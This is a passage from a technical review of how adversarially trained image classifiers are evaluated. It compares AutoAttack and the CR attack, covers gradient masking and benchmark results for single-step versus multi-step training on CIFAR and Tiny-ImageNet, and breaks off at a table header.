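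The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and each target class as linear, again using nine targets. It uses gradients of the logits rather than the loss, so it can work where cross-entropy has saturated.

Square Attack, the fourth attack, uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and uses the network's output scores to decide which to keep, for up to 5,000 queries. It can therefore find weaknesses in networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker, whatever the loss function.

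An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks: 100 iterations of the first, 900 each of the second and third, and 5,000 random queries from the fourth. This variety mattered for a deliberately discontinuous network that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. FAB left its clean accuracy of 79.28% unchanged, but targeted APGD lowered it to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four together to 18.50%. The original paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

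Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks with no random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of its attacks, giving a robust accuracy never more than 12 points above that of the best attack on the same network. For APGD on cross-entropy, the gap was as large as 89 points.

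### The 2020 parity claim under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein evaluated, among others, the FGSM-RS network that Wong and colleagues released and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The scores below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | FGSM-RS | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 45.90% | 44.75% |
| APGD on DLR, untargeted | 46.64% | 46.03% |
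| APGD on DLR, nine targets | 43.22% | 44.28% |
| AutoAttack | 43.21% | 44.04% |

FGSM-RS leads the PGD network by 1.15 points under the first attack and trails it by 0.83 under AutoAttack. Neither difference is large relative to the standard error, which is about half a point for each score with 10,000 test images. The table also covers only one network per method, and the PGD network is much wider.

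The middle rows help explain the reversal. Switching from cross-entropy to the ratio loss did not lower the FGSM-RS score, so saturated probabilities were not the problem. Targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it by 3.4 points, compared with 1.75 for the PGD network. Untargeted attacks apparently pursued a less effective wrong class more often against the single-step network. This failure is milder than the masking in Atzmon's network, but it is large enough to change the ranking of methods one point apart.

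On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the change was larger. AutoAttack lowered the FGSM-RS network's robust accuracy from a reported 88.77% to 82.93%. Square Attack alone lowered it to 83.07%, while APGD on cross-entropy lowered it only to 86.68%. The PGD network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 89.62% to 88.50%. Wong and colleagues, using their own PGD network, had measured a gap of 1.1 points between the two training methods under PGD. Under AutoAttack, the gap between the released networks is 5.6 points. The near-tie at ε = 0.3 therefore does not hold, though the exact verification by Wong and colleagues at ε = 0.1 is unaffected.

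### Reversals among newer methods

The FastAT benchmark of Pan and Yao shows the same effect with networks of equal size. Besides LIET, the instructive cases are SSAT (2021), which came from an analysis of catastrophic overfitting, and ELLE (2024), which penalizes nonlinearity in the loss. All scores are means of three runs on CIFAR-10. The fourth column shows results for CR, a second strong attack described below.

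| Training | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | CR attack | Drop from PGD-50 to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 44.50% | 2.0 |
| PGD, weight-averaged | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 50.51% | 3.7 |
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 49.93% | 6.0 |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 38.32% | 13.1 |
| ELLE | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% | 39.77% | 14.7 |

SSAT beats plain PGD training by 5.2 points under PGD-50 but loses to it by 6.0 points under AutoAttack. The standard deviation of SSAT's AutoAttack score is 1.55 points, so variation between runs cannot explain the 11-point swing.

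Adding PGD steps would not have revealed that SSAT's score was too high. Going from 10 to 50 steps lowered SSAT's score by 0.9 points and plain PGD training's by 2.0, so a convergence check would have suggested that SSAT's score was the more settled of the two. The attack had converged, but to perturbations that were not the worst available. Pan and Yao do not diagnose the cause, though a 13-point drop is consistent with gradient masking.

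LIET's reversal against weight-averaged PGD training is smaller but more typical. When AutoAttack replaces PGD-50, the benchmark's single-step methods other than SSAT and ELLE lose about 4.5 to 6.3 points, while weight-averaged PGD training loses 3.7. A PGD evaluation therefore favors single-step training by roughly one to two and a half points. That is enough to change the overall result on CIFAR-10, where seven single-step methods score above weight-averaged PGD training under PGD-50, one by only 0.01 points, but none does under AutoAttack.

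Results from the 2020 networks suggest that untargeted PGD more often moves toward the wrong class when it attacks a single-step network. Pan and Yao report only the combined AutoAttack score, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

### When two strong attacks disagree

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the CR attack as a faster alternative to AutoAttack. The attack first uses PGD to find the most likely wrong classes, then targets them one at a time, maximizing the loss on the correct class minus the loss on the target. Its distinctive feature is that it temporarily exceeds the perturbation budget, ε. When ε is 8 levels, the first 10 steps may change a pixel value by up to 12 levels. The limit then returns to 8, drops to 4 for a single step at step 20, and goes back to 8. This cycle repeats every 30 steps with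 smaller departures from 8. Changing the limit helps the search leave local maxima within the budget. After every step, the program clips a copy of the image to the true budget and tests it, so any adversarial example it reports is valid.

Pan and colleagues tested 105 published robust networks and measured a lower robust accuracy with the CR attack than with AutoAttack on 95 of them. The CR attack used about 1/38 as many forward passes and 1/16 as many backward passes. The two attacks agree to within 0.1 points for most rows of the benchmark, which is useful evidence because they search in different ways.

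ELLE's AutoAttack and CR scores differ by 7.3 points, and the spread between its three runs suggests that one failed run caused the gap. The standard deviation is 25.27 points under AutoAttack and 12.77 under the CR attack. If two of the runs trained normally and scored alike, the means and standard deviations imply that both reached about 47% under either attack. The third would then have scored about 3% under AutoAttack, 25% under the CR attack and 37% under PGD-50. These per-run scores are a reconstruction, but the two attacks give nearly the same value for the two normal runs, as they should if the reconstruction is right.

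On that reading, the two attacks give different results only for the failed network. Masked gradients would explain the difference, because the CR attack relies entirely on gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use them. The CR attack can also give the lower score. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, plain PGD training scored 20.81% under the CR attack and 21.44% under AutoAttack.

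### Validation attacks that miss a collapse

Researchers also run attacks during training, to choose which checkpoint to keep and to detect a collapse. They repeat these tests every epoch, so they use attacks that need little compute, and a network with masked gradients can pass the tests.

Pan tested a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 on a network undergoing catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under this attack rose to 86%, while PGD-10 showed that the network had little robustness left. Three such steps can move a pixel value at most 6 levels from its starting point, less than the budget of 8, and they leave little chance to correct a misleading first gradient.

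PGD-10 can also overstate robustness. One of Pan's single-step runs ended with a PGD-10 accuracy of 59.2% on validation images. On test images, the same network scored 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes the gap to the network memorizing the validation distribution. But the comparison changes both the images and the number of steps, and Pan gives no PGD-10 score on test images for this run, so part of the gap may be due to PGD-10 being a weaker attack.

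Pan detects other collapses using the cosine between the direction of the training attack and the direction of a PGD attack, which usually falls toward zero when a network collapses. In this run it stayed at 0.85, so it did not reveal the collapse. In another collapsed network, with a validation PGD-10 accuracy of 43.2% and an AutoAttack score of 7.5%, it had fallen to 0.055, which would have revealed the collapse. The first network's clean accuracy of 92.6% did hint at a collapse, because healthy runs of the same method reached about 80%.

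Checkpoint selection makes this worse. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images. If masking inflates that score at some point in training, they will keep the masked checkpoint instead of an unmasked one. PGD training is less prone to this problem because its training attack is similar to the one used for selection.

### When the order does not change

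A stronger attack often lowers every score without changing the ranking. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran AutoAttack on two of their single-step methods at 8/255 to check for gradient masking.

| Training | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 45.10% | 42.80 ± 0.58% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 44.54 ± 0.24% |

GradAlign still scores higher, though the gap shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7. Neither score falls by more than about 3 points, which is in line with the drops for ordinary adversarially trained networks in Croce and Hein's survey. The GradAlign penalty is designed to make the loss more linear, which could improve how the gradients look without removing adversarial examples, but the result gives no sign of this at this budget.

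However, this check compared only two single-step methods. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no AutoAttack scores for two-step or ten-step PGD training, so the 2.5-point gap between GradAlign and ten-step training was measured only with PGD. If their networks behaved like those in the FastAT benchmark, the gap would have been wider under AutoAttack. At 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy dropped much more, from 28.88% under PGD to 20.56% under AutoAttack.

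An evaluation that uses less compute may be good enough for healthy networks. Pan found that FAB and Square Attack added at most 0.02 points to the result of the two APGD attacks on networks trained with the paper's proposed method. PGD with 20 steps and five restarts also ranked images by difficulty almost exactly as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of 0.984. But an evaluator does not know in advance whether a network is healthy, and two attacks that rank images similarly may still rank training methods differently when the methods are half a point apart.

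### The limits of AutoAttack

An AutoAttack score is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. On the discontinuous network of Xiao and colleagues, they measured 18.50% robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack, but only 8.0% on 500 images when they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and 10 restarts.

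Later attacks have improved on AutoAttack more generally. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an attack that learns good starting directions for each network and stops working on images that seem too hard to attack. The paper reports tests on 47 defended networks and presents the attack as more reliable than AutoAttack, with less computation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's four hand-picked attacks with an automatic search for a good combination.

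AutoAttack's remaining weakness is that it attacks every network in the same way. An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs for a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes the standard checklist, which Carlini and colleagues drew up in 2019: use adaptive attacks, use a diverse set of attacks, and verify that they have converged. AutoAttack provides a diverse set of attacks and automates much of the convergence check, but it does not include adaptive attacks. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, therefore treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and takes the best known robust accuracy as the figure of interest.

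Croce and Hein had to adapt their attacks for networks with random components. They averaged 20 gradients at each step, because a single gradient was too noisy, and left out FAB, whose perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. Under the adapted attacks, one such defense had a robust accuracy of 26.3%, about half the 52.8% its paper had reported.

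Single-step training usually produces an ordinary network with nothing random or discontinuous in it, so adapting the attack is less important. It still matters because many of the newer methods add a penalty to the loss, which can cause masking. Pan warns about a penalty that compares the network's output on the perturbed image with its output at the training attack's starting point. This penalty favors networks that are flat in the direction the attack uses. An evaluator who knows this can start the attack from other points, or compute perturbations on a similar network trained without the penalty and test whether they transfer.

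AutoAttack's long running time is one reason papers use PGD instead for their secondary experiments. Pan and colleagues estimate that AutoAttack needs 115 and 177 hours on a single V100 graphics card for the two leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. Those networks are very large, and an 18-layer network takes far less time.

### A minimum protocol for a parity claim

A claim that a single-step method matches a multi-step one needs at least the following:

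1. Fix the budget, the margin and the number of runs before looking at any test scores.
2. Select checkpoints for both methods by the same rule, with an attack of at least ten steps. Treat a sudden rise in clean accuracy or FGSM accuracy as a possible collapse, even if the validation score looks good.
3. Run the complete AutoAttack on the whole test set, in single precision, for every run of both methods. Publish the score of each run, since a mean like ELLE's describes none of them.
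4. Publish the scores of the four parts and a PGD-50 score next to the combined one. Masking is likely if Square Attack beats the gradient attacks, or if the drop from PGD-50 is well beyond the 4 to 6 points that are usual for single-step networks on CIFAR-10.
5. Add a second strong attack, such as the CR attack, and an adaptive one if the method changes the loss or the network. Give the multi-step baseline the same attacks and the same effort, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.
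6. Compare the two methods image by image and give the uncertainty of the difference. If two networks disagree on 15% of 10,000 test images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.4 points, before any variation between training runs. A margin of a quarter of a point is then too fine for one pair of networks to test.

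## Comparisons under the same training recipe

A single-step method with a good training recipe can match a multi-step method with a poor one, but this is not evidence that the extra gradient steps are useless. A fair comparison uses the same network, schedule, loss and checkpoint rule for both methods, and changes only how they compute the training perturbations.

### The matched run of 2020

The older scores behind the 2020 parity claim came from different networks, but Wong and colleagues also trained seven-step PGD on the same 18-layer network as FGSM-RS, with the same fast recipe. The PGD network scored 4.63 points above FGSM-RS. The recipe's main techniques came from DAWNBench, a competition for training networks quickly. The learning rate rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls, so training needs tens of epochs instead of hundreds, and most of the arithmetic runs in half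 precision.

Even this pair differs in more than the attack. Wong and colleagues tuned the maximum learning rate separately for each method, and their timings imply that they trained PGD for about 40 epochs and FGSM-RS for 30. The extra epochs probably don't explain the gap, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar gap of 4.9 points when they trained both methods on the same fast schedule.

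With the fast recipe, PGD training scored 50.69%, up from the 45.80% reported by Mądry and colleagues, while free training scored 46.18%, close to the 46.33% in its original publication. The networks and evaluation attacks also changed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the recipe, but they suggest that the same change of recipe can add about five points to one method and nothing to another. Comparing methods under a common recipe can therefore still be unfair if the recipe suits some of them better than others.

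### One codebase for 21 methods

Pan and Yao built the FastAT benchmark because published methods differed in network, schedule and training data as well as in the attack. They reimplemented 18 single-step methods, free training and two versions of PGD training in one codebase. Every method trains ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant, PreActResNet-18, on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. The perturbation budget is 8/255 throughout.

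Training lasts 100 epochs in batches of 128, with the same optimizer, weight decay and learning-rate schedule for all methods. The program shifts and flips the training images at random but uses no images from outside the dataset. Pan and Yao state that they also used weight averaging and label smoothing with every method. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class from 100%, and their smoothing factor of 0.4 is large. They ran each method with three random seeds.

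The table gives AutoAttack accuracy with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Training | Difference from plain FGSM | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Several steps | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| PGD, weight-averaged | Several steps | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |
| LIET | Starts from a perturbation computed for the image's class; adds a penalty | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
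| FGSM-PGI | Starts from gradients saved earlier in training; adds a penalty | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% |
| N-FGSM | Starts from noise wider than the budget; no clipping afterwards | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| FGSM-RS | Starts from a random point in the box | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |

Pan and Yao's conclusion that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training depends on which PGD row is the proper reference. It holds against the first row on CIFAR-10, where 14 of the 18 single-step methods score above 44.33%, but none of them beats the second row, which uses weight averaging. Weight-averaged PGD training also beats all 18 on CIFAR-100, and on Tiny-ImageNet only LIET passes it, by 0.11 points.

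### What the plain PGD row lacks

Plain PGD training appears to be the only method in the benchmark without weight averaging. The benchmark has separate rows for PGD with and without averaging, which it would not need if every method used it. Memory use also supports this reading. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD took 1.30 GB, while the averaged version took 1.39 GB and every single-step method took at least that much. The gap is nearly the same on the other two datasets. Keeping a running average requires storing at least one more copy of the network, so plain PGD's lower memory use is consistent with training without one.

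But the lack of averaging seems too small to explain a gap of 6.2 points. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting* (2025), the paper in which Pan, Yao and two colleagues introduced LIET, contains an earlier comparison with the same network, optimizer, schedule, averaging rate and checkpoint rule. Its AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 are close to those of the benchmark for most methods:

| Training | LIET paper | FastAT benchmark |
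|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.68% | 44.33% |
| PGD, weight-averaged | 50.26% | 50.49% |
| LIET | 50.01% | 49.99% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.73% | 49.89% |
| N-FGSM | 47.97% | 47.77% |
| FGSM | 0.00% | 37.28% |

In the LIET paper, averaging raised the score of PGD training by 1.6 points. The rest of the benchmark's gap arises because plain PGD training scored 4.35 points lower than it had a year before, while the averaged version's score barely changed. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where plain PGD training's score fell from 25.48% to 21.44%. On Tiny-ImageNet its score rose by a point, but its earlier score there had varied widely between seeds.

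The benchmark's plain PGD network also looks weak beside older ones. It scored 46.31% under PGD with 50 steps, whereas 18-layer PGD networks trained by three different groups in 2020 reached 50–52%. Its clean accuracy was 85.35%, three points higher than in the LIET paper. High clean accuracy with low robust accuracy is typical of robust overfitting, which Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, describe as a decline in robust test accuracy that begins partway through training. A checkpoint from late in the run would show this pattern, and a network trained without label smoothing might too. Either would contradict the stated protocol, and Pan and Yao do not comment on the low score.

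Whatever the cause, the plain PGD result is a poor reference. N-FGSM beats plain PGD training by 3.4 points in the benchmark but trails it by 0.7 in the LIET paper, although N-FGSM's own score differs by only 0.2 points between the two. If plain PGD training had kept its earlier 48.68%, seven of the 18 single-step methods would have beaten it on CIFAR-10 instead of 14.

Weight averaging helps single-step training too, in one case far more than it helps PGD. Plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.00% in the LIET paper, and Pan attributes the fact that it did not collapse in the benchmark to the averaged weights. Because the same addition can add 37 points to one method and 1.6 to another, applying averaging and label smoothing to every method can still favor some of them, despite Pan and Yao's argument that it gives none an advantage. Rebuffi and colleagues found a similar interaction between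 data augmentation and weight averaging. Contrary to earlier findings, augmentation raised robust accuracy significantly once they combined the two. Still, comparing averaged networks with each other is clearly better than comparing them with unaveraged ones.

Pan and Yao do not say how many attack steps they used for their PGD results. In the LIET paper, PGD training used 5.5 times as much compute as FGSM training, which is exactly the ratio for ten steps. It took 4.8 times as long as FGSM training in that paper but only 3.5 times as long in the benchmark, which might mean that the benchmark used seven steps. But other compute-heavy methods also took less time relative to FGSM in the benchmark than in the LIET paper, so ten steps would fit as well. The uncertainty matters little here, because the weight-averaged PGD scores in the two papers agree to within a quarter of a point on all three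 datasets.

### Pan's guarded method

Pan has since proposed a single-step method that comes closer to weight-averaged PGD training than anything in the benchmark. It adds two penalties to the loss and restores the averaged weights if robust accuracy on validation images drops suddenly. Pan trained it under the benchmark's protocol and took all the other scores from the benchmark without retraining.

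| Dataset | Guarded method | PGD, weight-averaged | LIET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 49.99 ± 0.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 26.64 ± 0.13% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47 ± 0.11% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |

The pattern in these AutoAttack scores also holds under the CR attack, where the guarded method is 0.07 points behind weight-averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 and 0.79 points ahead on the other two datasets. The guard never intervened in the CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet runs that produced these means, so any lead there comes from the penalties.

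### Which differences exceed seed noise

Two runs of the same method with different seeds give slightly different scores, so a small lead may be luck. If one method has standard deviation s₁ over n₁ runs and the other has s₂ over n₂, the standard error of the difference between their means is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

For LIET and weight-averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10, both standard deviations are 0.15 points over three runs, so the difference between their means has a standard error of 0.12 points. Three runs per method give only rough estimates of the standard deviations. Under Welch's t-test, which accounts for this and for unequal spreads, the difference must exceed about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 95% level, compared with about two if there were many runs. That threshold is 0.34 points.

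The table shows the result of this calculation for each comparison with weight-averaged PGD training. A positive number means the single-step method scored higher, and the number in parentheses is the size a difference must exceed to stand out from seed noise.

| Single-step method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded method | −0.04 (0.34) | +0.25 (0.40) | +0.70 (0.33) |
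| LIET | −0.50 (0.34) | −0.26 (0.35) | +0.11 (0.33) |
| FGSM-PGI | −0.60 (0.31) | −0.61 (0.38) | −0.22 (0.33) |
| N-FGSM | −2.72 (0.89) | −2.04 (1.00) | −0.98 (0.33) |
| FGSM-RS | −7.40 (13.2) | −5.48 (5.5) | −3.44 (1.6) |

The guarded method's 0.70-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet is the only single-step lead larger than the noise. LIET's lead there, which Pan and Yao cite as a case of single-step training surpassing PGD, is well within the noise. The best of 18 methods is also more likely to have scored high by chance than weight-averaged PGD training, which is a single method.

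The guarded method's 0.25-point lead over weight-averaged PGD training on CIFAR-100 does not exceed the noise either, although Pan describes the method as outperforming PGD. The noise comes mainly from the spread of the three PGD runs. The guarded method's own spread of 0.04 is suspiciously small, because three of its four runs classified exactly the same number of the 10,000 images correctly (27.13%). At a neighboring setting of the penalty weights, the spread over four seeds was 0.14, which is probably closer to the true variation. Using that figure raises the threshold to 0.34 points, which is still more than the lead.

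FGSM-RS has the largest deficit in the table, 7.4 points on CIFAR-10, but three runs with a standard deviation of 5.33 are not enough to establish it.

Two methods are at parity only if the whole range of plausible differences between them fits inside the margin. A measured difference smaller than the noise isn't enough, because three noisy runs could hide a real gap. For LIET on CIFAR-10, the range is −0.84 to −0.16 points, so LIET is within one point of weight-averaged PGD training but may not be within half a point. The same holds on CIFAR-100, where the range is −0.61 to +0.09. FGSM-PGI is also within one point on all three datasets, though only barely on CIFAR-100. The guarded method is no more than half a point worse on any of the three. N-FGSM doesn't meet even the one-point margin on any dataset.

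In a second set of runs, from the LIET paper, LIET trailed weight-averaged PGD training by 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and led it by 0.21 on CIFAR-100 and 0.17 on Tiny-ImageNet, all within the noise. The CIFAR-100 difference changed sign between two papers with much the same recipe, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions from a quarter of a point.

Variation between seeds also doesn't include the error from the choice of test images. If the guarded and PGD networks give different results on a tenth of the images, that choice adds a standard error of about 0.3 points. The lead on Tiny-ImageNet is then a little over two standard errors, so it is likely, but not certain, to be real.

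### Penalties that the PGD reference does not have

The benchmark uses the same schedule and network for every method but lets each method define its own loss. LIET is based on the idea that a one-step perturbation contains information about the image's label, which the network can learn to use instead of becoming robust. For each class, LIET therefore computes an FGSM perturbation of a plain gray image and randomly adds it to or subtracts it from a training image. The usual single step starts from the resulting image. LIET also adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's output probabilities for the original and perturbed images. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

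The guarded method departs further from PGD training. If z_c are the logits for the original image and z_a those for the perturbed image, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(z_c, y) + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2 + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_*$$

where Z_c and Z_a stack the logits of all B images in a batch. The cross-entropy term uses only the original image. Perturbed images enter through the two penalties, which pull their logits toward those of the originals. The squared distance does this image by image. The last term is a nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it acts on the differences for the whole batch at once. On CIFAR-10 the method carries one more small term, left over from its development.

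Ordinary PGD training minimizes only the cross-entropy on perturbed images, so it differs from the guarded method in both the loss and the number of attack steps. A tie between them could mean that one step is as good as many, or that a better loss made up for a weaker attack.

N-FGSM gives a cleaner comparison because it changes only the way the program computes the perturbation. With the loss and recipe equal, it trails weight-averaged PGD training by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet, all well beyond seed noise. On this evidence extra steps still add robustness when everything else is the same, though less than the 4 to 5 points of 2020. (The evaluation attack changed too, so part of that narrowing may have other causes.)

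Whether the penalties make the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to train a robust network with little computation can use LIET as it is, regardless of which component makes the network robust. But testing whether one gradient step is enough means comparing attacks, so the multi-step reference should be trained with the same loss.

### Tuning and authorship

Pan found the penalty weights by small sweeps on each dataset, and they do not carry over. On CIFAR-10 the nuclear-norm weight γ is 4.0. That value reduced AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 11.20%, so Pan lowered it and adjusted the other weight m as well:

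| γ | m | AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 26.10% | 4 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 26.57% | 4 |
| 1.25 | 4.5 | 27.15% | 4 |

The last two adjustments added 1.05 points, four times the final lead over weight-averaged PGD training. Without them, the method would have been 0.8 points behind. LIET is tuned similarly. In its paper, λ is 200 on CIFAR-100 and 100 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the label-smoothing value is 0.6 on both CIFAR datasets and 0.8 on Tiny-ImageNet.

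Pan and Yao describe only the common settings for the PGD reference and report no search for the smoothing factor, averaging rate or weight decay that best suits multi-step training. Such a search might improve a PGD baseline by a few tenths of a point, which is about the size of the leads being compared.

Pan reports the sweeps in AutoAttack accuracy, which the protocol measures on the test set. If those scores guided the choice of weights, the final figures are slightly too high, because the best setting scored highest partly by chance. The effect is probably small on CIFAR-100, where raising γ from 1.25 to 1.5 barely changed the result (27.12% in a single run). Choosing the weights on validation images would have avoided this possible bias.

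Pan and Yao also have a conflict of interest, because they developed LIET and three other single-step methods in the benchmark. *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Pan, Li and Yao, 2024) introduced those three. Pan also devised the guarded method and is first author of the CR attack. LIET was developed under the benchmark's schedule, optimizer settings and averaging rate, so it was already tuned for this recipe, while methods from other groups ran under settings their designers never saw.

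The scores give little evidence that this distorted the ranking. On both CIFAR datasets, weight-averaged PGD training beats all four methods developed by the group that ran the benchmark. The best single-step score on CIFAR-10, 50.10%, comes from NuAT, a 2021 method from another group, although NuAT does badly on the harder datasets. GradAlign scored 47.99% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.54% in its designers' own shorter runs, so the reimplementation did not obviously weaken it. The unexplained weakness of plain PGD training is a more serious problem, because it is the only result that makes the main claim look stronger than it is. A rerun of the released code by another group would settle most of these doubts.

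### Multi-step training with the same additions

Researchers have also tried some of the additions to single-step methods with PGD training. In the LIET paper, weight averaging raised the AutoAttack score of PGD training by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. The GradAlign penalty did not improve two-step PGD in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2020 experiments.

Surprisingly, neither the benchmark nor Pan's paper includes PGD training with the penalties that the leading single-step methods use, although multi-step training with such a penalty is well established. TRADES is a multi-step method from 2019. Its loss, much like the guarded method's, combines cross-entropy on the original image with a penalty on the difference between the outputs for the original and the perturbed image. TRADES with weight averaging would have been a natural reference.

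It is hard to predict how much PGD training would gain from the penalties. They may mainly compensate for a weak attack, by smoothing the loss so that one step finds nearly the worst perturbation. Multi-step training benefits less from that smoothing, and the GradAlign result fits this view. But a penalty on the difference between two outputs also trains the network how to respond to a perturbed image, and that might be more useful with a stronger perturbation.

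The current margins are so thin that the size of the possible gain matters. The guarded method scores 2.7 points more than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, 2.3 more on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 more on Tiny-ImageNet. If weight-averaged PGD training gained half as much from the same loss, it would lead the guarded method by about 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100, and the two would be nearly tied on Tiny-ImageNet. If it gained nothing, the guarded method would remain nearly tied with it on CIFAR-10 and ahead on Tiny-ImageNet.

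## What happens as the perturbation budget grows

Nearly all the comparisons so far used a budget of 8/255, but on CIFAR-10, whether single-step training matches multi-step training depends heavily on the budget. At 2/255, the best single-step methods and ten-step PGD training give practically the same robust accuracy. At 16/255, the simplest single-step methods have no robust accuracy, and the better ones trail ten-step training by about 4 to 6 points under PGD attack.

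Single-step training can collapse through catastrophic overfitting, or it can stay stable to the end and still produce a less robust network than multi-step training. Newer methods mostly prevent the collapse. The robustness gap that remains without a collapse has proved harder to close, and researchers understand it less well.

### An example with two pixel values

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and changing them by a and b raises the loss by

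$$a + 0.2\,b - ab, \qquad |a|, |b| \le \varepsilon$$

The gradient at the original image is (1, 0.2). Both components are positive, so FGSM raises both values by ε, which increases the loss by 1.2ε − ε². Raising the first value by ε and lowering the second by ε increases the loss by 0.8ε + ε². The maximum always lies at one of these two corners of the box.

At ε = 0.1, FGSM raises the loss by 0.11 and the other corner raises it by only 0.09, so a single step finds the maximum. At ε = 0.6, FGSM raises the loss by 0.36, but the largest possible increase is 0.84. The better corner changes at ε = 0.2 because the derivative of the loss with respect to b is 0.2 − a, so raising b lowers the loss once a exceeds 0.2. FGSM still raises b because it sets the direction of both changes before it moves either value.

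PGD recomputes the gradient on the way. With a step size of 0.3, it reaches the maximum in four steps:

| Step | Gradient before the step | a | b | Loss gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | (1, −0.4) | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.72 |
| 4 | (1.3, −0.4) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.84 |

The first two rows also describe two-step PGD with steps of half the budget. It gains 0.60, well above FGSM's gain but below the maximum.

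The linear approximation predicts a gain of 1.2ε for FGSM, which is too high by ε² because it omits the term −ab. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.6 multiplies the predicted gain by 6 and the error by 36. Likewise, if a network's loss had the same curvature everywhere, raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 would double the predicted gain and quadruple the error.

Above ε = 1.2, the FGSM gain is negative, so the attack makes the image easier to classify. Something similar happens in real networks after a collapse. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) followed an FGSM-RS run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 that collapsed at epoch 91. From then on, the training attack corrected most of the network's misclassifications.

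The second-order argument does not strictly apply to common image networks, because their loss has kinks, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested it empirically. They took perturbations at corners of the box and set varying shares of their components to zero, which changed the overall length of the perturbation but kept the largest change to any pixel value at 8/255. The error of the linear approximation, averaged over 512 test images, depended strongly on that length and was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random corners.

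None of this predicts the budget at which single-step training stops working, because training itself changes how linear the loss is.

### Where each method collapses

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, in steps of 1/255, and attacked each network at its training budget. Up to 6/255, the choice of method hardly mattered. Plain FGSM training collapsed at larger budgets. FGSM-RS, which adds a random start, worked up to 9/255 but had 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. The table shows their results at 16/255, with standard deviations over five seeds.

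| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50-10) |
|---|---|---|
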